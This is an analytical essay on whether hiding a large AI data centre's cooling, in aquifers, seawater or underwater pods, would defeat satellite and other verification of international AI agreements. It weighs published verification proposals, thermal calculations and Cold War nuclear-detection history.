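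Sensors have improved greatly since 1957, when a U-2's best photographs covered a strip only five miles wide. Commercial satellites now photograph most places far more often than any spy plane could. But analysts have less time to detect a site while it is being built, because a company can build a large data centre in one or two years, whereas Krasnoyarsk-26 took eight years from authorisation to its first reactor.

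### What AI verification researchers expect

Most published work on AI verification treats heat as useful to verifiers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls infrared imaging "particularly promising" for finding concealed data centres because computing hardware gives off so much heat. The paper assumes that verifiers observe from a distance without entering the site, and that the heat is detectable from above. The second assumption fails if the heat goes into a deep aquifer.

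The paper's other main proposal, energy monitoring, does not depend on where the heat goes. States could obtain grid data through espionage or install devices that measure grid activity. Smaller violations would likely need more precise methods, according to the paper. A 300 MW load would be easy to measure, but it would be harder to tell which customer using that much power to investigate.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, rates both visual and infrared satellites as highly feasible within a year. The rating seems to describe how soon states could use them, since it comes with no estimate of how often they would succeed. The infrared proposal is to look for buildings whose temperature stays steady. An ordinary building warms by day and cools by night, but a data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range because its chips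 give off heat constantly. Analysts could test this on known sites. The infrared method would not work for a hall inside a mountain, which has no roof.

The same report warns that satellites probably cannot distinguish AI data centres from others, and may struggle to distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings. It suggests that cooling may be the key difference. If so, a site without visible cooling equipment would lack the feature that a visual search depends on.

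*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) starts from the methods of nuclear inspectors and assumes a good deal of access. It considers chips in undeclared buildings and in secret rooms at declared data centres. Inspectors would check the building against its design and watch the exits of rooms and facilities. Cooling evidence would do little to reveal a secret room. If a 300 MW site ran 10% more chips than declared, the extra heat would fall within the error of any estimate made from satellite images. An accurate meter on the site's cooling water or electricity supply would be more likely to detect the extra chips.

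*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which covers rules on large-scale computing, relies even less on overhead detection. Its six layers of verification use security features on the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and measures that depend on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Infrared and other imagery supplement these layers and help find hidden clusters when combined with inspections, suppliers' records and open sources. The CIA found Krasnoyarsk-26 in a similar way, using a photograph to make sense of reports from people who had been there.

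Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident, and put the threshold for reliable satellite detection at 10 MW. But that threshold depends on recognising cooling infrastructure, so it does not apply to a 300 MW site whose cooling is hidden.

### A quantitative test under the sea

Teague and colleagues go further than the others by calculating whether hidden cooling would be detectable. They assume a cluster of 75 to 100 sealed pods on the seabed, about 35 metres down, drawing 150 to 200 MW and covering 1.7 to 9 hectares. In their scenario, the verifier has satellites but no automatic right to enter the host state's waters.

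Their thermal estimate spreads the heat through the water flowing past the pods:

*temperature rise = heat ÷ (heat capacity of the water × current speed × plume width × mixing depth)*

They take 200 MW, a plume 100 metres wide and 10 metres deep, and a threshold of 0.3 °C, below which natural variation would hide the warming. The current that just reaches this threshold is:

*200 ÷ (4.0 × 0.3 × 100 × 10) ≈ 0.17 metres per second*

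In faster water the warming stays below the threshold. Teague and colleagues expect most open coasts to exceed this speed, so they consider thermal detection unlikely there. In calm water they calculate a rise of 0.7 °C, or about 2.4 °C in summer, when the warm upper layer mixes less with the water below. By the same formula, the example site's 300 MW would raise the warming above the threshold in any current slower than 0.25 metres per second.

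The formula is sound, but two of its inputs are questionable. Currents in nearly tideless seas such as the Baltic are often slower than the paper treats as usual. The threshold also suits a single image better than a year's average. In a year's average, a steady rise of 0.3 °C would begin to stand out, at least to someone who already suspected the location.

Sound might help a little in finding the pods. Their transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the electricity supply, and Teague and colleagues estimate that a floating listening device could detect this from 5 to 20 kilometres away. At that range, the device would usually be inside territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same hum, so a verifier would probably still need a sonar survey to identify the source.

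According to the paper, such a site would probably be easier to detect during construction. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables the site would need. The few shipyards able to build the pods are also well known. Maintenance would then bring ships back repeatedly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 accelerators, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 accelerators would stop about every half hour.

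The paper concludes that underwater data centres are possible but an unlikely way to cheat. This should not reassure verifiers much about water cooling in general, because the obstacles it identifies come from putting computers under water, and a hall on land that pipes in seawater avoids them. The paper considers underground sites and disguised industrial buildings more likely choices, although perhaps easier to detect once built.

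### What the claims rest on

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Remote observers can see warm water from a known outfall | Observation, at Daya Bay and Yongbyon |
| The United States had identified every Soviet fissile-material centre by 1965 | Historical records from both sides |
| A submerged 200 MW cluster would seldom show from orbit | Calculation from assumed depth, current and threshold |
| Infrared imaging is promising for concealed data centres | Judgement |
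| Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 MW | Judgement, informed by sites with visible cooling |
| States would sooner hide a data centre on land than under water | Judgement |

No published trial fills the gap between the first row and the fourth. Researchers could run one without a treaty by choosing a region with a few water-cooled data centres, withholding the locations from a team of analysts, and counting how many the team found and how many false alarms it raised. The results would be more useful than further opinions on whether infrared is promising.

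### The case that hidden cooling would defeat overhead detection

A site that puts its heat into a deep aquifer or well-mixed coastal water has no visible cooling towers or fans, and it can warm the surface too little for any thermal satellite now in use to detect. The recorded detections, such as the one at Daya Bay, involve much larger discharges, known outfalls, or both. Teague and colleagues cite a Korean nuclear plant where satellites tracked the plume for up to 100 kilometres, but that plant was rated at about 5,900 MW. If this is its electrical output, it released about 40 times as much heat as the example site. The Yongbyon discharges are smaller, but analysts had been studying that site for decades.

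This argument seems right about thermal images. No published work gives good reason to expect a satellite to find an unknown 300 MW discharge in favourable water, let alone one deep underground.

The argument is weaker against overhead detection as a whole, because ordinary photographs also show building work. Intakes, pumping stations, well fields, tunnel spoil and power lines must all appear at some point. A defender of the argument can answer that each of these has innocent uses, as the dispute over Syria's water supply shows, and that US analysts studied images of factory buildings near Krasnoyarsk for years without learning what they were for. That is a fair answer if verifiers have only images. If they can also ask for an explanation and visit, an ambiguous pumping station gives them a reason to do so.

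### The case that it would not

The Soviet Union hid its nuclear plants in ten closed cities, where it censored mail and severely punished leaks. The United States had no satellites at first but still found all the fissile-material centres. A state hiding an AI site today would face far better cameras and would have to obtain chips that others are trying to count.

Verifiers also have several chances. Suppose that overhead imagery, power records, chip suppliers' records and human sources each had a 40% chance of exposing a site, and that these chances were independent. At least one would succeed with a probability of:

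*1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 87%*

If hidden cooling cut the chance of detection by imagery from 40% to 10%, the total chance of detection would fall only to 81%. These percentages are invented, but they show why researchers who favour layers of verification worry less about any single form of concealment.

It is doubtful that the four methods are independent, though. A government that hides its cooling will probably also guard its power records and staff, so one well-run secrecy programme could weaken all four together. The Soviet record is also less reassuring than it looks, because Bukharin notes that plants without distinctive signatures seem to have escaped detection, including factories in Moscow and other large cities that made the non-nuclear parts of warheads. A data centre with no visible cooling plant may have more in common with those factories than with a reactor.

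The chance of finding a hidden site also depends on how long verifiers have to look. If they had a 10% chance of exposing the site in any given month, they would have a 92% chance over two years but only 27% over a three-month training run. The Americans had most of two decades to find the Soviet plants. Evidence from the construction period matters so much because it gives verifiers extra time before the computers start running, but the search has to begin during construction, while the trenches for the pipes are still open.
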